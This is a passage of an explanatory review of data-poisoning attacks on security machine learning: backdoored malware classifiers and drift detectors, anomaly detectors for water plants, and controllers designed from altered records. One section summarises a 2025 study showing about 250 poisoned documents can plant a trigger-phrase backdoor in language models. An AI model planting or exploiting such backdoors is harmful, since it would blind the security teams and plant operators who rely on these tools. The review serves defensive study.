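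| Study | Share of training data poisoned | Malware with the pattern that passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Yudin and colleagues, network traffic | 5% of harmless samples | 77 to 86% |
| Yudin and colleagues, Android | 2% | 59 to 73% |
| Yang and colleagues, Windows | 100 samples, about 0.3% | 87 to 100% |
| Yang and colleagues, Android | 500 samples, about 0.6% | over 99% |

Yudin and colleagues' poisoned models still classified between 97% and almost 100% of ordinary test samples correctly, so an accuracy check would probably have found nothing wrong. For the network experiments, they trained twelve poisoned models and kept the eight in which the backdoor worked more than 75% of the time. This selection was reasonable for testing a defence, but it makes the attack look more reliable than it was.

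The high success rates that Yang and colleagues reported need a different correction, because poisoning doesn't account for all of the effect. They also added the same patterns to malware and tested it on unpoisoned classifiers. This attack, known as evasion, often worked nearly as well. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing the pattern.

| Classifier and size of alteration | Passed without poisoning | Passed after poisoning |
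|---|---|---|
| Windows, small | 78 to 79% | 74 to 86% |
| Windows, largest allowed | 96 to 100% | 91 to 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 71 to 72% | 87 to 88% |
| Android, 500 features | 95 to 99% | over 99% |

For the Windows classifier, 1,000 poisoned samples made little consistent difference, and in some cases the attack succeeded less often after poisoning. For the Android classifier, 4,000 poisoned samples raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points when the alteration was small and very little when it was large. If a model is already easy to evade, a backdoor will appear very effective even if the poisoning did nothing. Defenders reading such studies therefore need the success rate against an unpoisoned model to judge what the poisoning added. If an organisation's classifier is easy to evade without poisoning, fixing that is more urgent than securing its training data.

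### A classifier and a drift detector working together

Many organisations use a classifier alongside a separate tool called a drift detector. The detector looks for files that differ from the training data, on the assumption that the classifier is most likely to be wrong about those. Berruz Chungata and colleagues explain that such tools usually examine the files and not the classifier's error rate, because calculating an error rate requires knowing which files were malicious, and that information is generally missing for new malware.

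Yang and colleagues tested the classifier and the drift detector together. The classifier judges every new file, and the drift detector ranks the files by how unusual they are. Analysts then inspect the most unusual files, usually 500, and block any malware they find. Malware gets through only if the classifier calls it harmless and the drift detector also ranks it too low to be inspected. The Windows test month contained 6,212 files and the Android month 4,103, so inspecting 500 meant checking about 8% and 12% of the files, respectively. This is a generous allowance, and a team with less time would catch less malware.

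They compared two published drift detectors. The first, CADE, trains an autoencoder to place files of the same class close together and files of different classes far apart. If a file lies at distance d from the centre of a class, and the training files of that class lie at a median distance m, the file's score for the class is

|d − m| / (b·m),

where b is a constant. CADE takes the file's lowest score over all classes and ranks the files with the highest results as the most unusual.

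Transcendent, the other detector, starts from a boundary between malware and harmless files. For each new file, it calculates a *credibility*, the share of training files in the predicted class that are on the wrong side of the boundary or at least as close to it as the new file. It also calculates a *confidence*, 1 minus the highest credibility the file has for any other class. The product of the two is low for a file that fits its predicted class poorly or fits another class too well.

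Malware that fools the classifier can still be caught by the drift detector, CADE, because the classifier checks only which side of the boundary a file is on, while CADE measures its distance from the centre of the harmless class. A larger alteration usually pushes malware further onto the harmless side, which makes the attack on the classifier more reliable. But it also produces combinations of features that no real harmless program has, so CADE places the file far from the harmless centre and sends it to the analysts. Beyond a certain size, larger alterations reduced the adversary's overall success against the classifier and CADE together.

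Transcendent did not penalise large alterations in the same way as CADE. It measures distance from the boundary, and a file can be far from both the boundary and every familiar example. CADE flags such a file as unusual, but Transcendent may place it firmly in the harmless class.

The adversary did much better against a version of Transcendent that used the malware classifier's internal representation of each file. When an attack evaded the Windows classifier, it usually evaded the drift detector too. This may be the study's most useful result for defenders, because it suggests that a second tool adds less protection when it relies on the same learned features as the first. An independently trained drift detector takes more work to maintain, but it is less likely to fail on the same files as the classifier.

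Poisoning the pair with more samples sometimes lowered the adversary's overall success. Yang and colleagues attribute this to CADE's autoencoder having to rebuild each file from its compressed description as well as sort files by class. To rebuild many similar poisoned files accurately, the autoencoder must keep their descriptions apart, but there is limited room near the centre of the harmless class. It therefore moves files with the backdoor pattern outwards, where they look unusual.

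Measurements of the autoencoders partly support this explanation. In the smaller of two autoencoders trained on Windows files, the average distance between malware carrying one kind of pattern and the centre of the harmless files rose from 1.15 after 100 poisoned samples to 2.33 after 1,000. Malware carrying patterns prepared against an ordinary classifier stayed at about 1.7 or 1.8 throughout. In the larger Windows autoencoder, the distances did not increase steadily and were slightly lower at 1,000 samples than at 100. For Android files, some distances rose even in the larger autoencoder. The crowding effect occurs in some configurations, but a defender cannot assume that it will.

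The study also shows a difference in how malware classifiers and plant detectors get their training data. A plant detector usually trains on records that raised no alarm, so corrupted records have to look normal. The malware team in this study retrains on the files that its drift detector ranks as most unusual, after analysts have labelled them. Poisoned files must therefore look unusual to be selected, while the malware that later exploits them must look ordinary to avoid inspection. This makes the attack harder, although the drift detector also retrains on the poisoned files and may stop ranking them as unusual.

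Several assumptions limit the study's conclusions. The adversary knew 10% of the training data and worked with copies of the models that it had built itself, which is more realistic than full knowledge. But the models were retrained only once, and every file added at retraining was poisoned. It is still unknown whether the same conflict would slow down an adversary who adds a few files a month over several years.

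### Finding backdoored samples among drifting ones

In work at Peraton Labs, Yudin and colleagues considered a worse situation, in which the model already contains a backdoor the defender does not know about. They wanted to stop malicious files that use the backdoor without discarding legitimate new files, which the model needs for retraining.

Their method relies on the fragility of a backdoor. They take a file, replace some of its important features with values from other files, and record how the model's raw score for "malicious" changes. They repeat this many times at several strengths and calculate

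change = |average score with replacements − original score| / |original score| × 100%.

If a file passes as harmless only because of a hidden pattern, replacing part of that pattern should reverse the decision and change the score greatly. A similar replacement should change the score less in a harmless file of a new kind, and least in one of a familiar kind.

In a test on network traffic, researchers left one application or botnet out of the training data and treated it as drift. With Gmail left out and 100 features replaced, backdoored samples changed by about 225%, Gmail traffic by about 150% and familiar traffic by 25 to 75%. When they left out Tinba, a botnet whose traffic resembled several other kinds, the backdoored samples still stood out, but the method could not distinguish Tinba from familiar traffic.

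The best threshold for separating backdoored samples from the rest was a change of about 140 to 160%. This is close to the average change for Gmail traffic, so a fair amount of legitimate new traffic would probably be mistaken for backdoored samples. The alternatives did worse on drifting data. DUBIOUS, an earlier detector for backdoored samples, caught 96% of them in ordinary conditions with an overall error rate of 32%, but its error rate rose to 72% when Gmail traffic appeared. On Android files, CADE could not reliably separate backdoored samples from drifting ones.

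In the Android test, backdoored files again changed most, followed by drifting files. But the drifting files were all malware, so this part of the test did not check whether the method would wrongly reject new harmless apps. The method also required 10,000 altered copies of each file, compared with 100 for the network traffic, which could mean a lot of computation for a service that receives thousands of files a day.

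The method examines files at the time of use and depends on a distinct pattern that replacements can disrupt. Slow poisoning of an anomaly detector may leave no such pattern, because it moves the boundary of normal behaviour for all records in a region. General methods for telling drift from poisoning must therefore examine how the data and the model change over time.

### Security tools built on language models

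Some newer security tools use large language models to read alerts, logs and program code. These models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. An experiment published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the result contradicts the natural assumption that an adversary would need to control a certain percentage of the training text. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of that text.

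The result undermines the idea that a large training set protects a language model by diluting the poison. But the figure of 250 does not apply to security classifiers in general. Dilution does protect an averaging detector with unlimited memory, where 250 hostile records added to a million clean ones move the average by at most 0.00025 radii. The malware experiments do not settle whether the number or the share of poisoned samples is decisive, because Yang and colleagues varied the number but kept the amount of clean data the same.

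The 2025 experiment also tested a different type of damage, gibberish after a fixed phrase, which is easy to produce and measure. A security tool would do more harm if it missed one kind of intrusion while handling everything else correctly, and the experiment did not test how many documents it would take to cause that. Its largest model was also much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

The finding is most relevant to security tools built on a general language model. Developers usually adapt such a model through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the task. The 2025 study found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning. A security company can check its own fine-tuning examples, but it usually cannot inspect the original developer's training text, so it may inherit a backdoor that it could not find by reviewing its own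 data.

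## How well do attack detectors in industrial plants withstand corrupted training data?

Much of the published evidence on plant detectors comes from recordings of one small water-treatment plant in Singapore. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used these recordings in 2020 to argue that detectors resist poisoning. In 2021, with a colleague in Italy, they used them to show that poisoning can succeed. In 2026 a Canadian group found that some types of detector fail after very little contamination while others barely change. A detector's resistance depends heavily on how engineers build and tune it, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

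### The SWaT testbed

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It filters about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, each with its own controller. Goh, Adepu and colleagues ran it without a break for 11 days from December 2015 and logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second, which gave 946,722 records (*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, 2017).

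The plant ran normally for the first seven days. Over the remaining four days, the researchers attacked it, usually at a single point, for a few minutes to an hour at a time. They count 36 attacks, but SUTD's data page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41. In one attack, 12 minutes of false tank-level readings disturbed the plant for nearly two hours.

None of these attacks corrupted a detector's training data. To study poisoning, researchers add false records to the normal part of the recordings, retrain a detector on the result and check whether it still flags one of the original attacks. These experiments run entirely on a computer, so the plant never reacts to the false readings.

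### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

The autoencoders in the Ben-Gurion studies work on sequences of consecutive records. With a sequence length of 20 and four signals, for example, the detector receives 80 numbers, compresses them to 53 and rebuilds all 80 from those. For each moment k it takes the largest error across the signals i,

rₖ = maxᵢ |rebuilt value − actual value|,

and raises an alarm when even the smallest of the latest few errors exceeds the detection threshold τ.

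The researchers scale each signal so that its normal range is 1 wide. A threshold of 0.2 then allows an error of up to a fifth of the normal range, or 20 centimetres for a tank whose level usually varies by a metre. If the last three errors are 0.35, 0.28 and 0.15, the detector compares the smallest, 0.15, with the threshold, so it raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.2.

Poisoning succeeds when retraining brings the error on the planned false readings below the threshold, without alarms along the way or on normal data.

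### Opposite results from one research group

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, selected ten SWaT attacks that falsify a sensor. They left out five others because the detector already predicted those sensors too poorly. For each of the ten, they used two methods to search for false records that would train the detector to accept the attack. Neither method found records that hid any of the ten attacks at full size. Most of these attacks set the sensor reading far outside the range of the training data, in one case to 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value is 1.

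Kravchik and Shabtai then shrank the attacks and managed to hide four of them, at between a third and 70% of the recorded size. Three of the four failed again once the detector also modelled two related sensors. The fourth had needed no poisoning because its reduced version was already below the detection threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped it. They concluded that detectors based on physical measurements are harder to poison than image classifiers.

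In 2021 Kravchik and colleagues used corrupted training data to hide all seven attacks they tried against a detector with a sequence length of 2. Six needed only one corrupted sample, which is a stretch of readings containing falsified values. Additional sensors had blocked poisoning in 2020, but they did not do so here, although the detector modelled three or four signals. For two of the attacks, it used the same four signals that had blocked poisoning in 2020 even when the attack was much reduced.

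| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, on several kinds of sensor | Seven, all on tank levels |
| Source of the attack data | Recorded attacks, reduced in size where necessary | Normal records altered to imitate the attacks |
| Signals modelled | Two, then four | Three or four |
| Sequence length | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Training stops at a mean squared error of | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Attacks hidden | None at full size, four when reduced | All seven at length 2, six at longer lengths |

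Neither study compared the two set-ups directly, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. One likely cause is the attack data. The 2021 team did not know the true tank levels behind the recorded false ones, so they recreated each attack by applying the same kind of change to normal records. The other sensors therefore kept their normal readings, and no false value differed from the true one by more than the width of the normal range. These attacks were probably easier to hide than the recorded ones.

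The networks also differed in accuracy. The 2020 network's mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is half of a 0.2 threshold. The network could therefore shift only slightly before it raised false alarms on normal data, which the researchers counted as a failure for the adversary. The 2021 network's typical error was only about 0.03. If this explains the reversal, a more accurate detector can be easier to poison, unless engineers also lower the threshold to match its accuracy.

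The ratio of clean to corrupted data may also matter. In the 2020 study, the retraining set contained a stretch of normal data ten times as long as the attack, and Kravchik and Shabtai found that the number of corrupted samples they needed grew roughly in proportion to the amount of clean data. A smaller share of clean data in the 2021 study would have made the adversary's task easier.

The 2021 study gives stronger evidence on whether poisoning is possible at all. The 2020 study shows only that two search methods failed, and a better method might still succeed, so its result is much weaker than the proved limits for averaging detectors. But the attacks recreated in the 2021 study may overstate how easy poisoning would be in a working plant.

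The 2021 paper also reports that, in tests on artificial signals, the adversary often needed more corrupted data than the original training set held. These signals were smooth repeating waves that stood in for plant data. The training set was as long as ten corrupted samples, and hiding a large change often took several times that many. On the SWaT data, successful poisoning took between 1 and 39 samples. With unlimited time, an adversary could make the detector accept almost any target on the artificial signals. This agrees with the theory for an adversary who falsifies every reading from a sensor.

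*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to a simulated chemical plant and two more water datasets: BATADAL, which simulates a distribution network, and WADI, which comes from a second physical testbed at SUTD. The team hid the chosen attacks in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset, sequence length and search method, so the weakness is not limited to SWaT.

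### Settings that raised resistance

Lowering the detection threshold made poisoning harder in every test where the researchers tried it. For one SWaT attack, they needed more corrupted samples as the threshold fell, and below a certain point they could no longer hide the attack. With a lower threshold, each false record has to be closer to normal to enter the training data, and the detector has to reconstruct the final attack more accurately for it to go unnoticed.

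Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data. The usual setting of 0.2 was four times as high as this plant required, and that choice caused part of the detector's weakness in 2021. Two of the seven attacks, in which the false level changes gradually, were so close to acceptable at 0.2 that one or two samples were enough to hide them at any sequence length. But the 0.05 figure comes from a few days of data from one plant, and ordinary drift over a year could cause steady false alarms with a threshold this tight.

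Longer sequences also helped, plausibly because the network has to rebuild a longer pattern, so a false reading must fit with more of what came before it. For each attack, the table gives the smaller number of samples from the two search methods, and then the median over the attacks that the researchers managed to hide. They tested three of the seven attacks at the stricter threshold of 0.1.

| Sequence length | Attacks hidden, of seven | Median samples needed | Range | Detection score (F1) |
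|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 to 11 | 0.846 (at length 1) |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 to 31 | 0.826 |
| 20 | 6 | 7 | 4 to 29 | 0.831 |
| 30 | 6 | 10 | 5 to 39 | 0.828 |

The last column shows the detector's F1 score without poisoning. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision p, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall r, the share of attack data the detector catches, as 2pr/(p + r). On all the SWaT attacks, it fell from 0.846 at sequence length 1 to 0.824 at length 40. With longer sequences, an operator would lose little accuracy and poisoning would take several times as many samples, but they prevented only one of the seven attacks outright.

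The most striking improvement came from running two detectors in parallel, with sequence lengths of 2 and 22, and raising an alarm if either did. The test used the artificial signals and one search method.

| Detector | Samples needed for a change of 0.4 | Samples needed for a change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length 2 alone | 5 | 8 |
| Length 22 alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

For the larger change, the pair required nearly five times as many samples as the two single detectors combined, and more than six times as much data as the training set held. Each false record had to look normal to both networks, and records that suited one often did not suit the other. The test covers only two sizes of change on simple waves, so the result is promising but still needs repeating on plant data. An operator using the pair would also receive false alarms from both detectors.

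The design of a network can limit which false readings poisoning can hide, even after repeated retraining. In the 2021 detector, normal readings ran from −0.5 to 0.5, and the last layer could not produce a value above 1. A false reading above 1.2 would therefore always leave an error above the threshold of 0.2, however long the poisoning had continued. This protects only against extreme values, and not against a full tank that reports a low level, because that reading is within the normal range but comes at the wrong time. On the artificial signals, the researchers could hide a change of up to 0.9 when it began at the low point of the wave and so stayed mostly within the normal range. When it began at the peak, they could hide a change of no more than 0.5.

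### Poison prepared for a different detector

In most of these experiments, the adversary knew everything about the detector. The 2022 extension tested whether poisoning still worked when the adversary knew less, again using the artificial signals.

The researchers first changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training. Poison prepared for one optimiser still worked in 13 cases with a second and in 9 cases with a third. The paper's text gives these as 40% and 28% of 32 successful cases, but its results table lists only 16 successes with the original optimiser, which would make the rates 81% and 56%. Changing the optimiser is therefore a weak defence, perhaps weaker than the paper suggests.

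Poison prepared for a detector with a long sequence usually failed against one with a shorter sequence, but poison prepared for a short sequence usually worked against a longer one. The second result seems to contradict the finding that longer sequences resist poisoning, probably because the false records reached the detector differently. In the transfer test, the researchers added them all to the training set at once, whereas in the main experiments each record first had to pass the current detector without raising an alarm. Longer sequences may therefore resist poisoning partly because they help keep false records out of the training data, a protection that an operator would lose by retraining on unfiltered data.

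Changing the detector's architecture protected it from the poisoning. The researchers trained a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns over time, on poisoned data prepared for an autoencoder. The network still detected the attack in all 70 combinations of settings.

This is good evidence that an adversary who guesses the architecture wrongly will fail, but the margin was narrower than it looks from the count. Kravchik and colleagues found that poisoning reduced the error that the attack produced in the convolutional network by about as much as in the autoencoder, though not enough to bring it below the threshold. With a looser threshold or more time, it might have done so. The study did not test an adversary who knew about both networks and prepared poison for the two together.

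### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated archives

Besides carefully designed poison, which is the worst case, plants face cruder contamination, such as attack records mislabeled as normal operation. Ozbek and colleagues compared 11 detectors on SWaT data after a single training run with such contamination. They added random attack records, added the attack records closest to the average of normal operation, or added slight random noise to normal records. The lowest score in the table is the worst F1 across the three methods and four contamination levels, from 1% to 10%.

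| Detector | How it judges a new record | Clean F1 | Attack records missed, clean | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Error after rebuilding from the main patterns | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Histogram-based (HBOS) | How rare each value is, one signal at a time | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
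| Robust covariance (MCD) | Distance from a centre that ignores outliers | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |
| Cluster-based (CBLOF) | Distance from the large clusters of normal data | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder, single records | Error after rebuilding | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder, sequences of 30 | Error after rebuilding | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | How crowded its surroundings are | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
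| Nearest neighbour (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-closest normal record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| Angle-based (ABOD) | Spread of angles to nearby records | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |

Four detectors lead on clean data, with scores between 0.87 and 0.88, but all four score much lower when the training data is contaminated. The three detectors at the bottom of the table end up practically useless. About 12% of the records belong to attacks, so a detector that flagged every record would score about 0.22.

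A small amount of contamination caused most of this damage. Adding random attack records equal to 1% of the clean pool cut the angle-based detector from 0.87 to 0.31, the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.85 to 0.34, the local outlier factor from 0.88 to 0.40 and the sequence autoencoder from 0.88 to 0.44. In this dataset, 1% is about 2,800 records, or some 46 minutes of plant time, so a single mislabelled attack lasting an hour could supply that many.

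The neighbour-based detectors fail because they compare each new record with the few training records closest to it, so a single attack record in the training set makes every similar record look normal. The stable detectors summarise the whole training set, and a small share of bad records changes that summary only slightly.

The researchers' data split makes the neighbour-based detectors look more fragile than they might be against a new attack. For every detector except the sequence autoencoder, they split the records at random, so readings taken a second apart could fall on different sides of the split. At 1% contamination, the training set contains roughly one attack record for every 20 seconds of attack. The test therefore measures whether a detector recognises an attack after training on fragments of it. This is realistic for an attack that recurs or that an adversary has introduced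 in advance, but a different attack would have fewer close matches in the training set.

PCA did well here, with a largest loss of 0.045, but badly in the backbone-network experiments of Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues. In those experiments the adversary shaped the extra traffic to turn the main patterns in a chosen direction, whereas Ozbek and colleagues chose attack records without regard to the detector they were testing. The low loss is therefore reassuring about accidents and careless record-keeping, but it is little evidence of how PCA would withstand an adversary who knows that the plant uses it.

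Noise in normal records had almost no effect on any detector. Ozbek and colleagues used small random errors that push readings up as often as down, so they largely cancel out. A slow poisoner would push readings in one direction, and the researchers note that their result does not cover biased, coordinated or persistent corruption of sensors.

The two autoencoders had an advantage in one test because they were the only detectors whose final settings the researchers chose partly by how well they coped with 10% near-average attack records. Even so, the single-record autoencoder lost 0.30 in its worst case, with random attack records. Every detector's threshold also depended on labelled attacks, which few plants have.

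An operator who fully trusts the archive would choose the sequence autoencoder, which misses 20% of attack records, compared with 31% for PCA. If the archive might contain even an hour of mislabelled attack data, PCA or the one-class SVM is safer. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the sequence autoencoder, so a plant could quickly retrain it from scratch after correcting the archive.

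*Towards a General Time Series Anomaly Detector* (2024) reports more encouraging results for a neural detector that learns from many datasets before use. The paper tests the detector after adding anomalies to the normal training data at rates of 0.1%, 5% and 10%. Performance declined only somewhat, which the paper describes as acceptable because 10% is far more than real archives are likely to contain. The detector also trains a second decoder on abnormal data, so an ordinary autoencoder may not be as tolerant. The 2026 results show that 1% is already too much for some widely used detectors.

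### Short recordings and well-informed adversaries

All the physical plant data in these studies comes from two water testbeds at one university. Wolsing (2026) warns in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* that industrial control systems are rarely identical, and that researchers have studied each kind of plant separately, with little effort to apply results from one kind to another. A threshold that causes no false alarms at SWaT may be useless in a refinery, and the 11 detectors may rank differently there.

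The Ben-Gurion experiments also modelled only a few of SWaT's 51 signals at a time. Poisoning a detector for the whole plant should be harder, because the adversary would have to preserve more relationships between signals. But a larger network also has more parameters to adjust, and the change between 2020 and 2021 shows that adding sensors alone doesn't guarantee protection.

Most of the poisoning experiments assume that the adversary can see inside the model and knows how the plant prepares its data. In *FEVA-ICS*, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues criticise evasion research for making the same assumption, which they say is rarely true of real installations. The failed transfer between architectures suggests that a less informed adversary would need considerably more luck, so the sample counts in these studies should not be read as forecasts of what an intruder would need.

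The largest gap in the evidence is the short span of the recordings. The main SWaT recording has seven days of normal operation, and SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page lists 14 for the second testbed. Researchers simulate months of retraining by reusing the same few days, so the data never include the effects of a change of season, a worn pump or a new filter. Kravchik and colleagues argue that such changes would erase the poison's effect and that operators would probably notice a prolonged attack. Both claims are reasonable, but researchers cannot test them on recordings this short. Changes in the plant could equally help the attacker if they led engineers to loosen the detection threshold or provided a believable explanation for a false trend.

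SUTD has since released more SWaT recordings without attacks, including 136 hours from June 2017 and a 105-hour run from December 2023. Researchers could use them to measure how much the plant has changed since 2015 and to test whether a poisoned detector would still accept the planned attack after such a change. The recordings are days long and separated by months or years, so they cannot be used to replay a year of weekly retraining.

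## What happens when a controller is learned from corrupted data?

Unlike a poisoned detector, which fails to report problems, a controller designed from corrupted records can cause them. Its commands to pumps, valves and motors may push the process further from its target.

### Feedback and stability

The control loop described earlier is a form of feedback, and it works only if the controller responds to each measurement with the right strength. Suppose the level in a tank is x centimetres above target, and the controller opens a drain valve by K·x units. If each unit of opening lowers the level by b centimetres before the next measurement, the new difference is

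x_next = (1 − bK)·x.

With b = 0.5 and K = 1, the difference halves at every step, from 10 centimetres to 5 and then 2.5. With K = 5, the factor 1 − bK is −1.5, so the controller overcorrects and the level goes from 10 centimetres too high to 15 too low and then 22.5 too high. The loop is stable only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, so a designer must know something about b to choose K safely.

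Engineers traditionally obtain such values by building a mathematical model of the process. In data-driven control, they instead design the controller directly from recorded inputs (commands) and outputs (measurements), which saves a lot of work when the process is hard to model.

False records also lead directly to a faulty design. Suppose someone has altered the stored levels so that the valve seems to have only a fifth of its real effect, or 0.1 centimetres per unit. A designer who wants the difference to halve at each step will choose K = 5. Every calculation based on the records will show that this loop is stable, but on the real tank each step multiplies the difference by −1.5, so the level swings more and more widely.

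According to *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023), the first step in data-driven control is to check whether the records are sufficient to design a controller. By the usual test, given in *Robust Direct Data-Driven Control for Probabilistic Systems* (2023), records are informative if a single controller stabilises every process that could have produced them. If the tank's records show only that b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, they are informative, because K = 1 works for every value in that range. But if unknown disturbances of any size could have affected the records, b could have almost any value, and no single K works for all of them.

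### How much damage altered records can do

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, simulated a flexible mechanical transmission. They tuned its controller from 512 recorded samples, using a method for matching a response chosen by the designer. They then altered the records by a limited amount and repeated the test 512 times. The table gives results for an experiment with randomly varied commands. The percentages in the first two columns give the alteration's overall size relative to the original signal's.

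| Change to recorded commands | Change to recorded measurements | Unstable loops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 5.7% | 0 to 0.2% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 54.7% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 88.9% |

Random noise had little effect on the controller's performance, even when it changed the commands by 20%. So a method that tolerates ordinary measurement error can still fail when someone chooses the errors deliberately.

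Almost no loops became unstable when the command records were intact, and Russo and Proutiere conclude that strictly checking those records could reduce the harm. This is fairly easy because the engineers chose the commands themselves and can keep a separate copy.

The designer's performance measure was a poor indicator of instability, so an operator would need to test stability separately. When the recorded commands consisted of a single pulse, larger changes to the measurements worsened performance by that measure, but with a 20% change to the commands, they reduced the share of unstable loops from 47% to under 2%.

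Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, proved that an adversary who alters only the stored measurements, leaving the command records intact, can make every controller designed from the data destabilise the real process. The adversary does not need a model of the process or knowledge of the design method. The proof assumes that the process is linear, meaning that its response to two commands together is the sum of its responses to each. It also assumes that sensors measure the complete state of the process, that the recorded commands are varied enough, and that the designer chooses a linear controller that stabilises the process as it appears in the records.

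The two findings are compatible because the alterations differ greatly in size. Russo and Proutiere changed the measurements by at most 5.7%. Digge and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor recorded for 15 steps, and the altered measurements grew exponentially and soon far exceeded the true ones. A check against the reactor's physical limits might well have caught them. Digge and colleagues also prove that when alterations of the same kind stay below a certain size, at least one controller stabilises both the apparent process and the real one, but the designer cannot know which controller it is.

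Digge and colleagues observe that engineers have a chance to notice inconsistent data when they build a model, and that data-driven control removes this chance. An operator could restore the check by estimating a simple model from the records anyway and comparing it with what is known about the equipment.

Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, likewise recommends combining prior knowledge of the process with independent statistical tests. In one of his examples, an altered command record had the same statistical properties as a genuine one, so it would have passed a test of the commands alone. But the altered commands no longer explained how the process had responded. A statistic that measures this link was about 233 for 1,000 clean samples and 0.15 for the altered ones. Testing commands and measurements together can therefore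 reveal tampering that separate tests miss. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a record is clean, because Russo also found alterations that damage the design and pass the classical tests.

### Why no test of the data alone can certify it

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) show in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that better statistics cannot close this gap. They consider engineers who run an experiment on a linear process and store the results. The commands and some measurements are in protected storage, and the other measurements are exposed. The adversary knows everything about the process and may change the exposed records in any way. The operator knows which records are exposed, but not whether anyone has altered them.

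Suppose a file shows an outflow of 5 litres a second whenever the water in a tank is 2 metres deep. In one plant, the drain passes 5 litres a second at that depth, and the file is clean. In another, the drain passes 10, and someone has halved every stored outflow value. The two files are identical, so a program that reads only the file must give the same result for both. It will either raise a false alarm at the first plant or miss the corruption at the second.

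Shinohara and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises whenever at least one sensor's records are exposed. For any clean file that isn't all zeros, there is another process whose altered records would be identical to it, so a detector that accepts the clean file must also accept the altered one.

This means detection can't be guaranteed, though many alterations may still be detectable. A detector can find clumsy tampering that leaves a file no clean linear process could have produced. The operator of the second plant might also know from the size of the drain that it should pass about 10 litres a second. The proof doesn't rule out using such knowledge, because it comes from outside the file.

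The exposed records are also useless to a designer who wants a worst-case guarantee. Any mismatch between a candidate process and the exposed records could be the adversary's work, so those records cannot rule out any process that the protected records allow. Shinohara and colleagues prove that the best worst-case design does not use the exposed records. This is the situation described earlier, in which disturbances of unlimited size make records uninformative.

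An operator can still make some use of exposed records if they can justify a limit on the corruption. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, work out exactly when altered records still allow a stabilising controller, if the alterations stay within a known bound. Kim and Lavaei (2025), in *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks*, recover a close approximation of the process from its measurements under attacks of any size, as long as the attacks are rare. Shinohara and colleagues mention a third possibility, that the operator has a long enough stretch of data known to be clean.

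Slow poisoning doesn't meet the requirement that attacks be rare, because it makes small changes at nearly every step. A bound on the size of the changes suits it better, but the operator must know that bound in advance, and small changes may add up to more than it allows. Records from before the intruder gained access would be the most useful, if the operator could date the intrusion.

Shinohara and colleagues prove that a designer who relies on the stored data alone cannot guarantee that an exposed measurement will stay within a fixed safety limit. The real process may well respect the limit, but the data are also consistent with other processes that would violate it. They therefore recommend keeping the records of every measurement with a hard safety limit in protected storage. A plant that cannot protect all its records could start with those.

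### Why extra sensors do not solve the problem

Additional sensors help when the operator has a model of the process. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) shows that a controller can stabilise a linear process despite attacks on a certain number of sensors if it can still work out the true state. *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems* (2016) states that an operator can identify attacks on up to q sensors if and only if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2q are removed.

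For a tank with five level gauges, each sufficient on its own, q is 2. If two gauges give false readings, the other three still agree, so the operator can tell which to trust.

This works because the operator knows that all five gauges should show the same level. In the setting that Shinohara and colleagues study, nobody knows how each sensor's readings relate to the state of the process. Five records that disagree could then all be unaltered and measure different quantities. A sixth sensor would only add another unknown relation, and knowing the maximum number of altered records doesn't help either.

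Most plants are better documented than that. An operator normally knows that two gauges on the same tank should agree, which restores much of the value of a spare gauge. But this advantage disappears if the design software receives only unlabelled columns of numbers, or if an intruder can edit the sensor descriptions as well as the readings.

### Secure DeePC

Shinohara and colleagues use these limits to design a defence that builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which plans ahead by combining pieces of old data.

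DeePC cuts the stored record into short overlapping stretches and divides each stretch into a "past" and a "future" part. At each step, the controller looks for a weighted sum of stretches whose past part matches the latest live data. If g is the list of weights, it must satisfy

U_past · g = recent commands, Y_past · g = recent measurements,

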